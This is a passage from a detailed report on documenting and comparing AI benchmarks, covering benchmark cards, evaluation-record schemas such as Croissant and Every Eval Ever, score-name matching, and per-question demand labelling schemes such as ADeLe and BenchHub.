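Language models were more reliable at rearranging existing text. When Toma and colleagues used one to sort model cards under standard headings, a typical card lost 4.5% of its information, and 1.9% of sections contained misplaced text. Benchmark makers who have already written a thorough description could therefore use a language model to convert it to a standard card with little checking.

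Both studies used models that are no longer the best available, and newer ones may do better. Nobody has published comparable error rates for benchmark cards.

### Who fills in the cards and keeps them current

Reuel and colleagues, whose *Evaluation Cards* database includes automatically generated benchmark cards, argue that forms that evaluators fill in by hand have rarely caught on. Evaluators have often already reported the same facts in a paper or a model card, so a new form duplicates their work. The alternative is for a program to collect what they have published.

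Model cards suggest that the argument is only partly right, because developers of popular models do write something, but most don't write much. When Toma and colleagues looked up the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face, 993 had a card, but only 231 (25%) of the 926 cards in English contained at least 1,000 words of description. Hugging Face treats any project's introductory text file as its model card, so having one takes very little effort.

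Reuel and colleagues left the maintenance field in their database for developers to fill in, and it was empty in every entry. This is only weak evidence about voluntary reporting, because the database was new and many developers may not have known that the field existed.

Automation has provided cards for many more benchmarks than volunteers have. Auto-BenchmarkCard supplied the cards for about a third of the benchmarks in the database. According to *What Evaluation Cards is built on*, a guide from EvalEval, the research coalition behind the database, every family of related benchmarks has a card. One card for a whole family is a compromise, because benchmarks in a family can differ in details that a user needs.

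The same coalition also relies on a form, adapted from Meta's questionnaire, for Every Eval Ever, its shared collection of test results. EvalEval's *Eval Factsheets* says each evaluation in the collection should have a factsheet, which contributors should fill in online. If the coalition published the share of evaluations with a factsheet, that would be a good test of whether people complete such forms when asked to as part of a project they already contribute to.

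Keeping cards up to date is harder than creating them. Sokol and colleagues store theirs in a public repository where anyone can propose changes, but they admit that they can't guarantee people will keep contributing and that it isn't clear who is responsible for a card. They suggest notifying a benchmark's owners whenever somebody edits its card and having reviewers check the changes. They also worry that a detailed list of a benchmark's weaknesses could help people cheat on it.

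Benchmarks gain new versions and lose faulty items, but their papers, the richest source for automatic drafts, seldom change after publication. Running the program again will therefore produce the same outdated card unless the developers have also updated the Hugging Face page or the Unitxt entry.

Having a program draft the card and the benchmark's authors correct it could avoid some of these problems. Correcting a draft takes much less effort than starting with an empty form, and the 25 replies to Sokol and colleagues' email show that some authors are willing to do it when asked. Sokol and colleagues asked only once, so it is unknown whether authors would do it again for each new version.

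## Machine-readable schemas for benchmarks and their results

A benchmark card helps a person understand one benchmark, but software that compares thousands of scores needs much stricter records. These records must use one name for each model, benchmark and metric, state the unit of every score and the settings used to produce it, and identify the exact items that the model answered. Four schemas each meet some of these requirements. Croissant describes datasets, Croissant Tasks describes tests, Every Eval Ever describes runs, and Evaluation Cards joins records of all these kinds.

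### How scores under one name can differ

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of scores that look comparable but aren't. The language model LLaMA 65B has a published MMLU score of 63.7% from HELM's harness and another of 48.8% from the LM Evaluation Harness, another widely used program. A leaderboard that mixed scores from the two harnesses would rank models partly by the software that tested them.

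Units cause similar trouble. Researchers who compress a model often check for damage by measuring its perplexity, which shows how badly it predicts ordinary text (lower is better). Some scripts average the prediction error over tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text, and others average it over words:

token perplexity = e^(total error / number of tokens)

word perplexity = e^(total error / number of words)

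| Model | Token perplexity | Word perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

According to Batzner and colleagues, each model's total error is the same in both columns. A reader who found 5.47 in one paper and 8.79 in another, both called "perplexity", could wrongly conclude that compression had harmed Llama. The unit also affects comparisons between models. Llama's perplexity is half of OPT's when measured per token, but 72% of OPT's when measured per word.

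Even the items can differ between two runs of the same benchmark without anyone noticing. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared each item's results with HELM's official ones. In one benchmark, Entity-Matching, the model must judge whether two shop listings describe the same product. Both runs had 1,000 items with the same ID numbers, but not one item was the same. HELM draws the items at random from a table in a way that should give the same selection every time, but a newer version of pandas, a data-processing library, had put the table's rows in a different order. A program that matched items by ID number would have compared answers to different questions.

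### Croissant: files, fields and splits

The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) sets out version 1.1 of the dataset format, released in January by MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium. A Croissant file is a linked-data description of a dataset. It gives general facts such as the name, licence, creator and version, lists the data files, and describes the fields in each record. For CycIC, it could specify that every multiple-choice record has a question, five options and the number of the correct option.

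Each file can have a checksum, a code computed from its contents. Two evaluators whose files have the same checksum know that they started from the same data. MLCommons strongly recommends checksums but doesn't require them, and it advises makers of constantly updated datasets to omit them for files that may still change. A checksum wouldn't have prevented the Entity-Matching problem, because the source files were identical and the difference arose when HELM selected items from them.

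Croissant also provides standard terms for splits. One dataset may call its development items "val" and another "validation", but both can link their name to the same standard term so that a program can match them.

There is no such standard list for topics or reasoning types. Makers can add keywords for the whole dataset, either as free text or as terms with formal definitions. They can also declare that a field holds a label for each record and link the label's values to an outside vocabulary. This could connect CycIC's "temporal reasoning" label to a definition in an ontology. But Croissant only describes labels that a dataset already has, and software that reads the file still needs a way to interpret the outside vocabulary.

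### Croissant Tasks: the problem and the solution

*Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, May 2026) extended the Croissant format from describing datasets to also describing how to test a model. A task record can include the input data, the output, the model or code that performs the task, the computing environment and settings, the evaluation, and any subtasks.

The main idea is to put the problem and the solution in separate files. A benchmark's makers publish the problem file once. It contains the parts that they supply, with placeholders for everything else. Anyone who tests a model can then publish a solution file that links to the problem and fills in the placeholders. The example in the paper is MMLU, simplified here:

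| Part | Problem file | Solution file |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The MMLU dataset on Hugging Face | The same, through the link |
| Output | Placeholder: a letter from A to D | The model's answers |
| Model | Open | A small OpenAI model |
| Evaluation | Placeholder: accuracy | 25.9% |
| Subtasks | Humanities, science and others | A score for each |

The score is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, but the record would have the same form for a model that scored 95%. A program can check that a solution supplies every part the problem file requires and reject an answer such as "E", which doesn't fit the output format.

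The format is weakest at describing scoring rules. It stores a metric as a name or a link, and Benjelloun and colleagues advise keeping more detailed rules in separate documents if the schema can't express them. "Perplexity" would therefore be a valid entry, even though a reader couldn't tell from it whether to divide by the number of tokens or words.

### Two experiments with AI agents

Benjelloun and colleagues tested the Croissant Tasks format on five benchmark papers that NeurIPS had selected for special presentation in 2025. An AI agent read each paper and wrote the Croissant Tasks files, which experts then compared with the paper. The agent filled in 100% of the relevant fields for four papers and 87% for CoRe, a test of reasoning about computer code, for an average of 97.4%. It missed three settings on page 30 of CoRe's 55-page paper. A later attempt found all three, so the format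 could represent them.

In the other experiment, an agent had to write working code for one of the published tests in each paper. It worked either from the Croissant Tasks files alone or from the paper alone, and people could give it up to three hints. Experts judged that it implemented an average of 97.1% of the metrics correctly with the files and 90% with the papers.

The whole difference came from NOVA, a test of finding and describing rare abnormalities in brain scans. Benjelloun and colleagues count 12 of its 14 metrics as correct when built from the files and 7 when built from the paper. But they describe errors in three of the metrics built from the files, which would leave 11 correct and lower the average to 95.7%. One error was calculating a metric called "accuracy" with the formula for a different measure, which is easy to do when the record contains little more than a name.

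A correct metric also doesn't guarantee a matching score. The experts accepted the implementation behind every rebuilt score in this table:

| Test | Published score | Rebuilt from files | Rebuilt from paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbsenceBench, code changes (F1) | 40.0% | 23.4% | 44.7% |
| CoRe, one subtask (F1) | 92.5% | 94.6% | 80.2% |
| MedSG-Bench, largest model (overlap) | 26.5% | 14.4% | 28.1% |
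| NOVA, binary F1 | 5.3% | 87.3% | 89.1% |
| SAGE-Eval, safety score | 30.8% | 34.6% | 32.7% |

F1 penalises both missed answers and false alarms. Some of the gaps between the published and rebuilt scores have causes unrelated to the format. The rebuilt AbsenceBench and NOVA tests used newer models than the published ones, and the published CoRe score covers 1,584 items while the rebuilt subtask had 489. But two of the gaps show how much scores depend on small settings.

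In AbsenceBench, a model must identify which lines are missing from a text. For changes to code, the paper's prompt limits the model to the changed lines, but the agent that had only the files wrote a more general prompt. On average, the model listed 26 lines per item with the agent's prompt and 13 with the paper's, while the correct number was about four.

The CoRe result is stranger, because the agent with the files copied the test less faithfully but came closer to the published score. It didn't know about the paper's limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, because the first agent had missed it and left it out of the files. All 489 of its answers were valid. The agent that read the paper followed the limit, and 15 of its 489 answers were invalid, probably because the model sometimes used up the limit on hidden reasoning.

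These experiments suggest that a compact description is often enough for an agent to write suitable test code, but they don't show that it is enough to reproduce a score. Five papers are a small sample, and papers that a leading conference singles out are probably better documented than most.

### Every Eval Ever: a record of each run

Batzner and colleagues released their paper on Every Eval Ever in June 2026. It is both a schema for test results and a public collection of them. A record of a model's run on CycIC might look like this:

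| Part of the record | Contents | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, and their relationship to the model's developer | An independent university group |
| Harness | Name and version | Inspect, with its version number |
| Model | Name, and the service or software that ran it | A model on its developer's own service |
| Settings | Temperature, maximum length and so on | Temperature 0 |
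| Result | Metric, range, direction and score | Accuracy from 0 to 1, higher is better, 0.9 |
| Items (optional) | Prompt, reference answer, output and mark | The Rob question, "graveyard", correct |

The schema needs to state whether higher or lower scores are better, because 0.31 may be a good score on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but a poor one on a programming test. For agents, the record for each test item can also include every tool call.

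Batzner and colleagues made few fields compulsory to avoid excluding older results. By May 2026 the collection had more than 200,000 results in 31 formats, but the records had large gaps. With each format weighted equally, 77% of records specified the metric, 27% the service that ran the model, and 23% the temperature. Without that weighting, the service was missing or "unknown" in about 98% of records.

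The collection keeps conflicting results, so both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores can stay, each listed with its harness. Users decide whether to compare them. Nobody can edit a record after the maintainers accept it. A contributor who finds a mistake adds a corrected record that links to the old one, so that earlier analyses still work.

The item records exposed the Entity-Matching problem. Each item can have a hash, a code computed from its prompt and reference answer, and the two sets of items had no hashes in common. The other 13 benchmarks matched, which gave 39 usable comparisons across the three models. On one reasoning benchmark, the official answers from the model Pythia-6.9B were all blank and had scored zero, because every answer had begun with a line break, which the harness treated as the signal to stop. The new run served the model with different software and got real answers, some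 of them correct.

In that case the records showed that there was a problem but not what had caused it. The researchers had to check HELM's own files and code to find out which service had run the official test.

Hashes are better at detecting that items differ than at recognising the same item in two harnesses. For HELM runs, the hash covers the whole prompt, including any instructions the harness adds. If two harnesses introduced the Rob question with different instructions, it would get two hashes, and a program would treat it as two items.

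### Evaluation Cards: the path of a score

Evaluation Cards, also from June 2026, is built on top of these records. Reuel and colleagues take runs from Every Eval Ever, benchmark descriptions from Auto-BenchmarkCard, and model details from public catalogues. They then give each score a path with five levels. One of their examples is the claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH:

| Level | Meaning | This score |
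|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection of benchmarks that somebody reports together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, has a composite of 15 benchmarks. The path shows that the claim concerns MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems, rather than the full MATH benchmark. A score on MATH's algebra problems would have a different path, so a program would not treat the two scores as the same.

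The path records what somebody measured but not how they measured it. Elsewhere in the same paper, Artificial Analysis's score for GPT-5 on MATH-500 is 98.9%. The software averages an organisation's results over different settings before comparing organisations, which may explain the difference. A reader would need the run records to check this.

The levels also overlap in practice. A composite usually draws on several families, so it doesn't fit neatly into one. In another of the paper's examples, an MMLU-Pro score from a HELM collection is listed under the HELM family instead of MMLU. A search for the MMLU family could miss that score, although a search for MMLU-Pro would find it.

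The HELM example shows why the levels are useful. The original record lists six scores for GPT-4o, five from separate benchmarks and one that is their mean. The software marks the mean as a summary and leaves it out of overall averages, which would otherwise count the same results twice.

### Matching names

These paths depend on matching names correctly. Every Eval Ever's list of the most-tested models has "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" in seventh place with 610 results and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" in eighth with 604. Together they have 1,214 results, three more than GPT-4, which is in second place. The collection's total of 22,235 models is therefore probably too high.

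The software behind Evaluation Cards tries to match each name in up to three ways, and stops at the first success:

1. It looks for the exact name in a table of known aliases.
2. It ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation, so "MMLU-Pro" and "mmlu pro" become the same.
3. It removes certain endings, such as those that mark a compressed copy of a model.

If nothing matches, the software keeps the original name and flags it for a person to review. It stores any details it removes from a name separately, so "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" becomes "GPT-4o" with the date in its own field. Merging compressed copies of a model with the original is riskier, because compression can lower the model's scores.

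In Reuel and colleagues' hand-checked samples, the software matched 86.7% of metrics correctly, compared with the 98.3% of models and 77.4% of benchmarks mentioned earlier. A score needs all three. If the errors were independent, the share of scores with every name correct would be:

0.983 × 0.867 × 0.774 ≈ 0.66

The true share may be higher, because well-known benchmarks have more scores and are probably easier to match. But the researchers had refined their rules on the same collection, so the software may do worse on new data.

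Even the number of benchmarks is uncertain. Reuel and colleagues say they started with 555 names and merged 15 pairs of duplicates, which should leave 540, but they report 635.

### Four signals

Each score or benchmark then gets up to four signals, which tell readers what to be careful about:

| Signal | Question | How the software answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Are basic settings missing? | Looks for the temperature and maximum length and, for agents, the harness, plan and limits |
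| Completeness | How well documented is the benchmark? | Averages 28 fields |
| Provenance | Who reported the score? | Separates developers from outside evaluators, and lists risks from the benchmark's card |
| Comparability | Do reported scores disagree? | Flags gaps of more than 5% of the metric's range |

The reproducibility signal would miss the cause of the MMLU disagreement, because it checks for the harness only on agent tests.

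The comparability signal uses a simple formula:

gap = (highest score − lowest score) / (metric's maximum − metric's minimum)

For the conflicting GPT-5 scores on MATH-500 described earlier, the gap is:

(0.989 − 0.847) / (1 − 0) = 0.142

This is well above 0.05, so the software flags it. But the same threshold doesn't suit every test. Scores of 95% and 99% would not be flagged as different, although the lower score means five times as many errors. On a test with 30 items, two extra correct answers would trigger a flag, though that could easily happen by chance. Perplexity has no maximum, so the formula doesn't work for it unless somebody picks one.

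Reuel and colleagues chose not to give grades or pass marks. After interviewing 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, they built two views of the same records. Researchers can see which settings are missing, while other readers can read in a plain sentence that nobody documented how the model was prompted.

### Eighteen category tags

Evaluation Cards also has tags for filtering benchmarks by subject. The 18 tags come from an existing survey of benchmarks, and a benchmark can have several:

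- **Language and knowledge:** core language skills, knowledge
- **Reasoning:** logical, commonsense, applied
- **Subjects:** mathematics, natural sciences, humanities and social sciences, law, finance, software engineering
- **Model behaviour:** safety, hallucination, robustness
- **Kinds of test:** agentic, multimodal
- **Everything else:** general, other

The original is a single flat list, grouped here for convenience. The list mixes topics, reasoning types and test formats, which complicates some searches. For example, a law benchmark that requires logical reasoning needs two tags, because a search for logical reasoning will miss it if it is tagged only "law".

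Claude Haiku 4.5 tagged the benchmarks in batches of 50, using only their names. The researchers checked the first batch and then gave the model two extra rules, one of which reserved "safety" for tests of harmful behaviour. At the end, they reviewed all the tags, changed 17 entries (2.7%) and marked four others as ambiguous.

One of the four was TempCompass, which tests whether models understand time in videos. Its tags are "knowledge" and "robustness". Somebody looking for tests of temporal reasoning would have no reason to search for either, and no tag mentions time.

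The 2.7% is a minimum error rate, because the reviewers could correct only the mistakes they noticed. Reuel and colleagues report no independent second set of tags. For their literature review, by contrast, two people separately classified 730 recommendations and agreed closely (kappa of about 0.87 to 0.90).

### Which schemas cover topic and reasoning type

All four schemas can help somebody rerun or check a test. They do much less for somebody who wants to know what it covers:

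| Schema | Topic | Reasoning type | Help with rerunning a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croissant | Optional keywords or item labels | Optional item labels | Files, checksums and splits |
| Croissant Tasks | Only through the dataset or subtask names | Only through the dataset or subtask names | Inputs, output format, metric names and settings |
| Every Eval Ever | Optional notes on items | Optional notes on items | Harness, settings and item outputs |
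| Evaluation Cards | Subject areas from the benchmark card, and tags | Three broad tags | Lists of missing settings |

Only Evaluation Cards has its own list of reasoning types, and it applies them to whole benchmarks.

Together, the schemas could link item labels to item scores, which ITO and the MCS ontology did not do. CycIC's makers could publish their labels in Croissant, and evaluators could publish item results in Every Eval Ever with matching IDs or hashes. The optional notes in Every Eval Ever can also hold tags, but contributors choose the wording.

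### Who uses the schemas

Croissant has by far the strongest support. NeurIPS requires it, and the dataset-sharing sites Hugging Face and Kaggle have adopted it.

Croissant Tasks was still a proposal when Benjelloun and colleagues described it. They present support from benchmark platforms as a goal, and expect leading conferences will have to require the files before most researchers provide them.

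Every Eval Ever has converters for Inspect, HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness, so people who use these harnesses can add results without retyping them. The harnesses don't produce the records themselves, so somebody still has to run the converter and submit the output. Volunteers have also written programs that copy results from public leaderboards. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research papers, and 12% from Hugging Face. The size of the collection therefore depends more on how much its contributors have gathered than on how many organisations report in this format.

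Evaluation Cards has a public website that updates daily from the other collections. In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues were working on integrating it with Hugging Face and were in contact with government AI institutes in the United States and Britain.

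## Labelling each question by what it demands

Croissant and Every Eval Ever can store a label for every question, but somebody has to produce the labels. Several projects now use language models to label thousands of questions from many benchmarks under one scheme. The resulting labels often don't match what a benchmark's name suggests.

The most detailed scheme is ADeLe, short for Annotated Demand Levels. A language model grades each question on 18 scales, each measuring how much the question involves a particular ability, kind of knowledge or other source of difficulty. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues applied it to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Researchers at Cambridge, Microsoft Research and Princeton started the project, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's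 *ADeLe v1.0*.

### Eighteen demands on one scale

Every item gets a level from 0 to 5+ on each demand:

| Group | Demands |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | Attention and scanning, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing the limits of one's knowledge, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial and physical reasoning |
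| Knowledge (5) | Everyday life, formal sciences, natural sciences, applied sciences, social sciences and humanities |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere), volume (how long the task takes a competent person) |

The volume and atypicality labels separate lack of ability from other causes of failure. For example, getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, although the arithmetic is the same. A nineteenth label, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guesser would be wrong. For the Rob question, it would be 80% if the guesser chose at random, but only 50% if they ruled out the unmentioned places.

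Each rubric describes one demand and its six levels, with three example questions per level. In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for the marble might be level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o labelled each item on 18 rubrics, producing 289,944 labels. It received one rubric and one item at a time, reasoned step by step and ended with a whole number.

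To make the levels comparable, Zhou and colleagues tied them to how many people could answer an item. As a rule of thumb, one person in ten can answer a level 2 item, one in a hundred a level 3 item, and one in ten thousand a level 5 item. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 roughly match elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Nobody has calibrated these proportions, and one in a hundred seems low for a high-school question. Calibration matters because Zhou and colleagues want level 4 to be twice as demanding as level 2.

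### Do people and models agree on the levels?

Five of the paper's authors checked the labels on 50 items for each demand, with three of them rating each item independently. If their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the item until they agreed. Otherwise the majority rating stood.

They measured agreement with an index called r_WG:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance expected from random ratings)

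On a six-level scale, random ratings have a variance of about 2.92. If three people rate an item 2, 3 and 3, the variance is 0.33 and the index is 0.89.

Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before any discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the final human ratings averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 for applied sciences to 0.94 for verbal expression and natural sciences. Researchers usually treat anything above 0.7 as good.

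These figures can't be compared with the much lower kappas for reasoning types in ARC because r_WG, unlike kappa, doesn't account for how common each level is. Two people who flipped a coin between levels 2 and 3 for every item would have an average r_WG of about 0.91. The researchers partly guarded against this by including at least three items from every level. Their check shows that GPT-4o's ratings are seldom far from human ones, but not that it reliably tells neighbouring levels apart.

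Some items were beyond the human raters' expertise, and the raters couldn't always explain their ratings afterwards. Rating 50 items on one rubric took 30 to 60 minutes. At that pace, one person would need roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours to label the whole set.

### Benchmarks that miss their target

A benchmark's demand profile shows how many of its items fall at each level of each demand. Zhou and colleagues used these profiles to define two tests of whether a benchmark measures what its makers intended:

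- **Sensitivity:** on the demands that the makers want to measure, the average level is at least 2 and the standard deviation is at least 1.
- **Specificity:** on every other demand, the average level is below 2.

A small invented example shows how a reasoning test can fail both. Suppose someone publishes these five questions as a test of temporal reasoning, and a labeller gives them these levels:

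| Question | Logical reasoning | Everyday knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Where will Rob go on July 27? | 1 | 1 |
| Which came first, the Moon landing or the fall of the Berlin Wall? | 1 | 2 |
| Who led Britain when the Berlin Wall fell? | 1 | 3 |
| Which club did a certain footballer play for in March 1987? | 1 | 4 |
| Which club did a little-known reserve player join after leaving his first? | 2 | 5 |
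| **Average** | **1.2** | **3.0** |
| **Standard deviation** | **0.4** | **1.4** |

The questions require nearly the same reasoning but very different knowledge. If one model scored 40% and another 80%, the gap would most likely be due to a difference in football knowledge.

Several real benchmarks resemble this example:

| Benchmark | Intended target | Demands with a high average and wide spread |
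|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Applied sciences, social sciences |
| LSAT | Analytical and logical reasoning, reading comprehension | Everyday knowledge, social sciences |
| MenatQA, TempReason, TimeQA | Temporal reasoning about events | Everyday knowledge |
| MedCalcBench | Medical knowledge and calculation | Attention and scanning |
| LiveBench Reasoning | Logical and spatial reasoning | Abstraction, identifying relevant information |
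| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | Logical reasoning, abstraction, attention, identifying relevant information |

Only five of the 20 benchmarks were sensitive to any demand their makers wanted to measure. Nine were sensitive only to other demands, and six to none. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no benchmark did well on both sensitivity and specificity.

Confusing knowledge with reasoning can also make scores look contradictory. One tested model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH, a mathematics benchmark, and 59.1% on GPQA. GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH's easy items but much more knowledge of natural and applied sciences, so the lower GPQA score is poor evidence of weaker reasoning.

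The criteria are strict enough that a logic test could fail them even though it clearly required logic. If every item were at level 4, the test would fail the sensitivity criterion because its levels wouldn't vary. This may have happened to TruthQuest, a test of reasoning from suppositions, which wasn't sensitive to any demand even though GPT-4o answered only 43% of its items correctly.

The verdicts also depend on how the researchers translated each benchmark's aims into ADeLe's demands. Temporal reasoning isn't one of those demands, so they treated it as quantitative and logical reasoning. They showed that MenatQA, TempReason and TimeQA lack a wide range of logical difficulty, but the items may still test an understanding of time. Almost a fifth of the items come from benchmarks of temporal reasoning, according to the counts in the preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory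 and Predictive Power* (2025), yet a search of ADeLe's labels couldn't pick out the questions about time.

The profiles describe cleaned samples rather than whole benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues drew up to 500 items per task, for a total of 21,996, and then removed 27% of them. They removed most of these because GPT-4o labelled them wrong, subjective or ambiguous, or because two language models gave them conflicting grades. A person reviewed 50 items with supposedly wrong reference answers, agreed that 32% were wrong and couldn't tell for 62%.

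### Predicting success on new questions

Demand levels can describe models as well as benchmarks. To estimate a model's ability on one demand, Zhou and colleagues use only the items on which no other demand has a higher level. They then fit a falling S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, had an estimated ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, based on about 3,800 items, and answered 62% of them correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the level 5 items 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. An ability estimate should therefore change less than an average score when the mix of easy and hard items changes.

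Estimates for the strongest models are less certain. The researchers assume that every model's success rate falls to zero by level 20, and they give this assumed point half of the total weight when fitting the curve. It most affects estimates of abilities above 5, where the items provide little evidence.

A stricter test of the labels is whether they predict which questions a model will get right. For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a random forest, a standard prediction method, on the 19 labels. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the question instead:

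- a random forest that received an average of numerical codes for the words in the question
- a small Llama model that they had fine-tuned to predict success from the full text

They held out random items, then whole tasks, then whole benchmarks. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

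| Held-out items | Demand levels | Word codes | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar material, predictions based on demand levels were no better than the fine-tuned model's. They were better on new benchmarks, where the predictor based on word codes did slightly worse than guessing. Their probabilities were also more realistic, differing from the actual success rates on new benchmarks by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

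The predictions were weakest for a reasoning model on new benchmarks, which is where they would now be most useful. For GPT-4o, the AUROC fell from 0.88 on random items to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of very hard items and to gaps in the combinations of demands that their benchmarks cover. Today's leading models are far stronger than o1, so the shortage of hard items is probably worse for them.

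Good predictions don't prove that every label is accurate. The researchers say that atypicality, volume and unguessability account for an important part of the predictive power, and none measures reasoning or knowledge. According to the preprint, six labels predicted about as well as all 19. Errors in the labels for modelling other minds might therefore go unnoticed, especially as only around 300 items involved that demand.

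ADeLe predicted better than two older ways of sorting questions, which Zhou and colleagues describe in the supplement to their 2026 paper. One is Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank tasks from recalling facts to evaluating ideas. The other sorts requests into six kinds, such as summarising and retrieving information.

### From abilities to tendencies

More of an ability never hurts, but a tendency such as caution can be too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) extended demand labels to such tendencies, which they call propensities, in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. Several of them had also worked on ADeLe, so their study is not an independent replication.

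In one of their examples, a model can have $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A very cautious model would take the $10 and a reckless one would gamble on the $500. An item therefore gets two labels instead of one, marking the lowest and highest levels of risk aversion at which a model is still likely to choose well. The chance of success is roughly:

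P = A × S(a(θ − lower limit)) × S(a(upper limit − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the model's tendency, and S is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The number a controls how sharply success falls outside the band, and A scales the chance of success to 1 in the middle of the band. Without the upper limit, the formula reduces to the usual one for abilities.

GPT-4.1 labelled the items for risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red over blue, and readiness to answer without knowing, using rubrics that run from −3 to +3. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other of a tendency and tested them on deliberately easy questions, so that failures would reflect the tendency rather than a lack of ability. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Tendencies and abilities together predicted success better than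 either alone.

### BenchHub: sorting items by subject and skill

Someone choosing a test for a legal chatbot may care more about finding legal questions than about levels of difficulty. *BenchHub* helps with this by applying simpler labels to many more items. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) describes a collection of 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks in ten languages, mostly English and Korean.

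BenchHub records the task, answer format and use of tools for each dataset as a whole. Each item then gets three labels of its own:

| Label | Values | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Six broad areas with 64 subdivisions | 87.1% |
| Skill | Knowledge, reasoning, or values and alignment | 96.7% |
| Cultural target | General or local | 98.6% |

A fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, assigns the item labels. Its developers measured its accuracy on validation sets labelled by people or from existing metadata. They also checked how labelling errors affect BenchHub's results, but only for error rates up to 1.5%. The model's error rate is within that range for cultural target but well above it for skill (3.3%) and subject (12.9%). If the 12.9% rate holds for the whole collection, more than 100,000 items have the wrong subject label.

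Skill is also easier to label accurately because it has only three possible values. The Rob question would presumably be labelled "reasoning", along with clock arithmetic and every logic puzzle in the collection.

According to the subject labels, 65.1% of the English items fell outside the subjects that the makers of each benchmark said it covered. Even if every labelling error had wrongly placed an item outside its benchmark's subjects, the true share would still be about 52%. ToolBench, for example, tests the use of software tools but has questions that require knowledge of old basketball rosters. Two of the researchers independently identified each English benchmark's stated subjects from its documentation, and they agreed on 91.7% of the benchmarks.

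Benchmarks with similar purposes can cover very different mixes of subjects. More than half of the questions in MMLU concern the humanities and social sciences, while 76.1% of those in its Korean counterpart, KMMLU, concern science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model may therefore score higher on one than the other because of the subjects rather than the language.

A change in the mixture can reverse a ranking even if no model changes. Suppose model A gets 90% of science questions and 70% of arts questions right, while model B gets 80% and 85%:

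| Mixture | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Half science, half arts | 80% | 82.5% |
| 80% science, 20% arts | 86% | 81% |

BenchHub found many such reversals among 15 open models. For 29.5% of the pairs, the model that did better on science did worse on art and sports. The researchers then built 1,000-item tests in English and Korean, 100 times with each of four mixtures. They drew items at random, evenly across subjects, or in the proportions of two popular evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. A model's average accuracy varied by 3.4 percentage points across the four mixtures in English and by 5.0 in Korean.

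Just over half of the comparisons between mixtures showed a statistically significant change in a model's rank. With 100 repetitions, even a small shift can be significant, so the overall order of the models could stay much the same. But in a test matched to a legal chatbot, for example, the top two models swapped places. The mixture matters most when the leading models are close, as they often are when someone has to choose between them.

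### Labels for finding the cause of a failure

Neither BenchHub nor ADeLe separates a wrong answer from a right answer in the wrong form. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, label items from 16 benchmarks on four dimensions that make this possible. The right-hand column shows how a labeller might describe the Rob question:

| Dimension | What it records | Rob question |
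|---|---|---|
| Background condition | The information available to the model | A short text, plus unstated facts about the calendar |
| Task type | What the model has to do | Answer a commonsense question |
| Solving operation | The steps that lead to the answer | Match a date to a season, then a season to a place |
| Output constraint | The form in which the scorer accepts the answer | One of five options |

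Li and colleagues call a group of items that share all four labels a capability slice. They judge a model's weaknesses by slice because a whole benchmark is too mixed and a single item is too unreliable.

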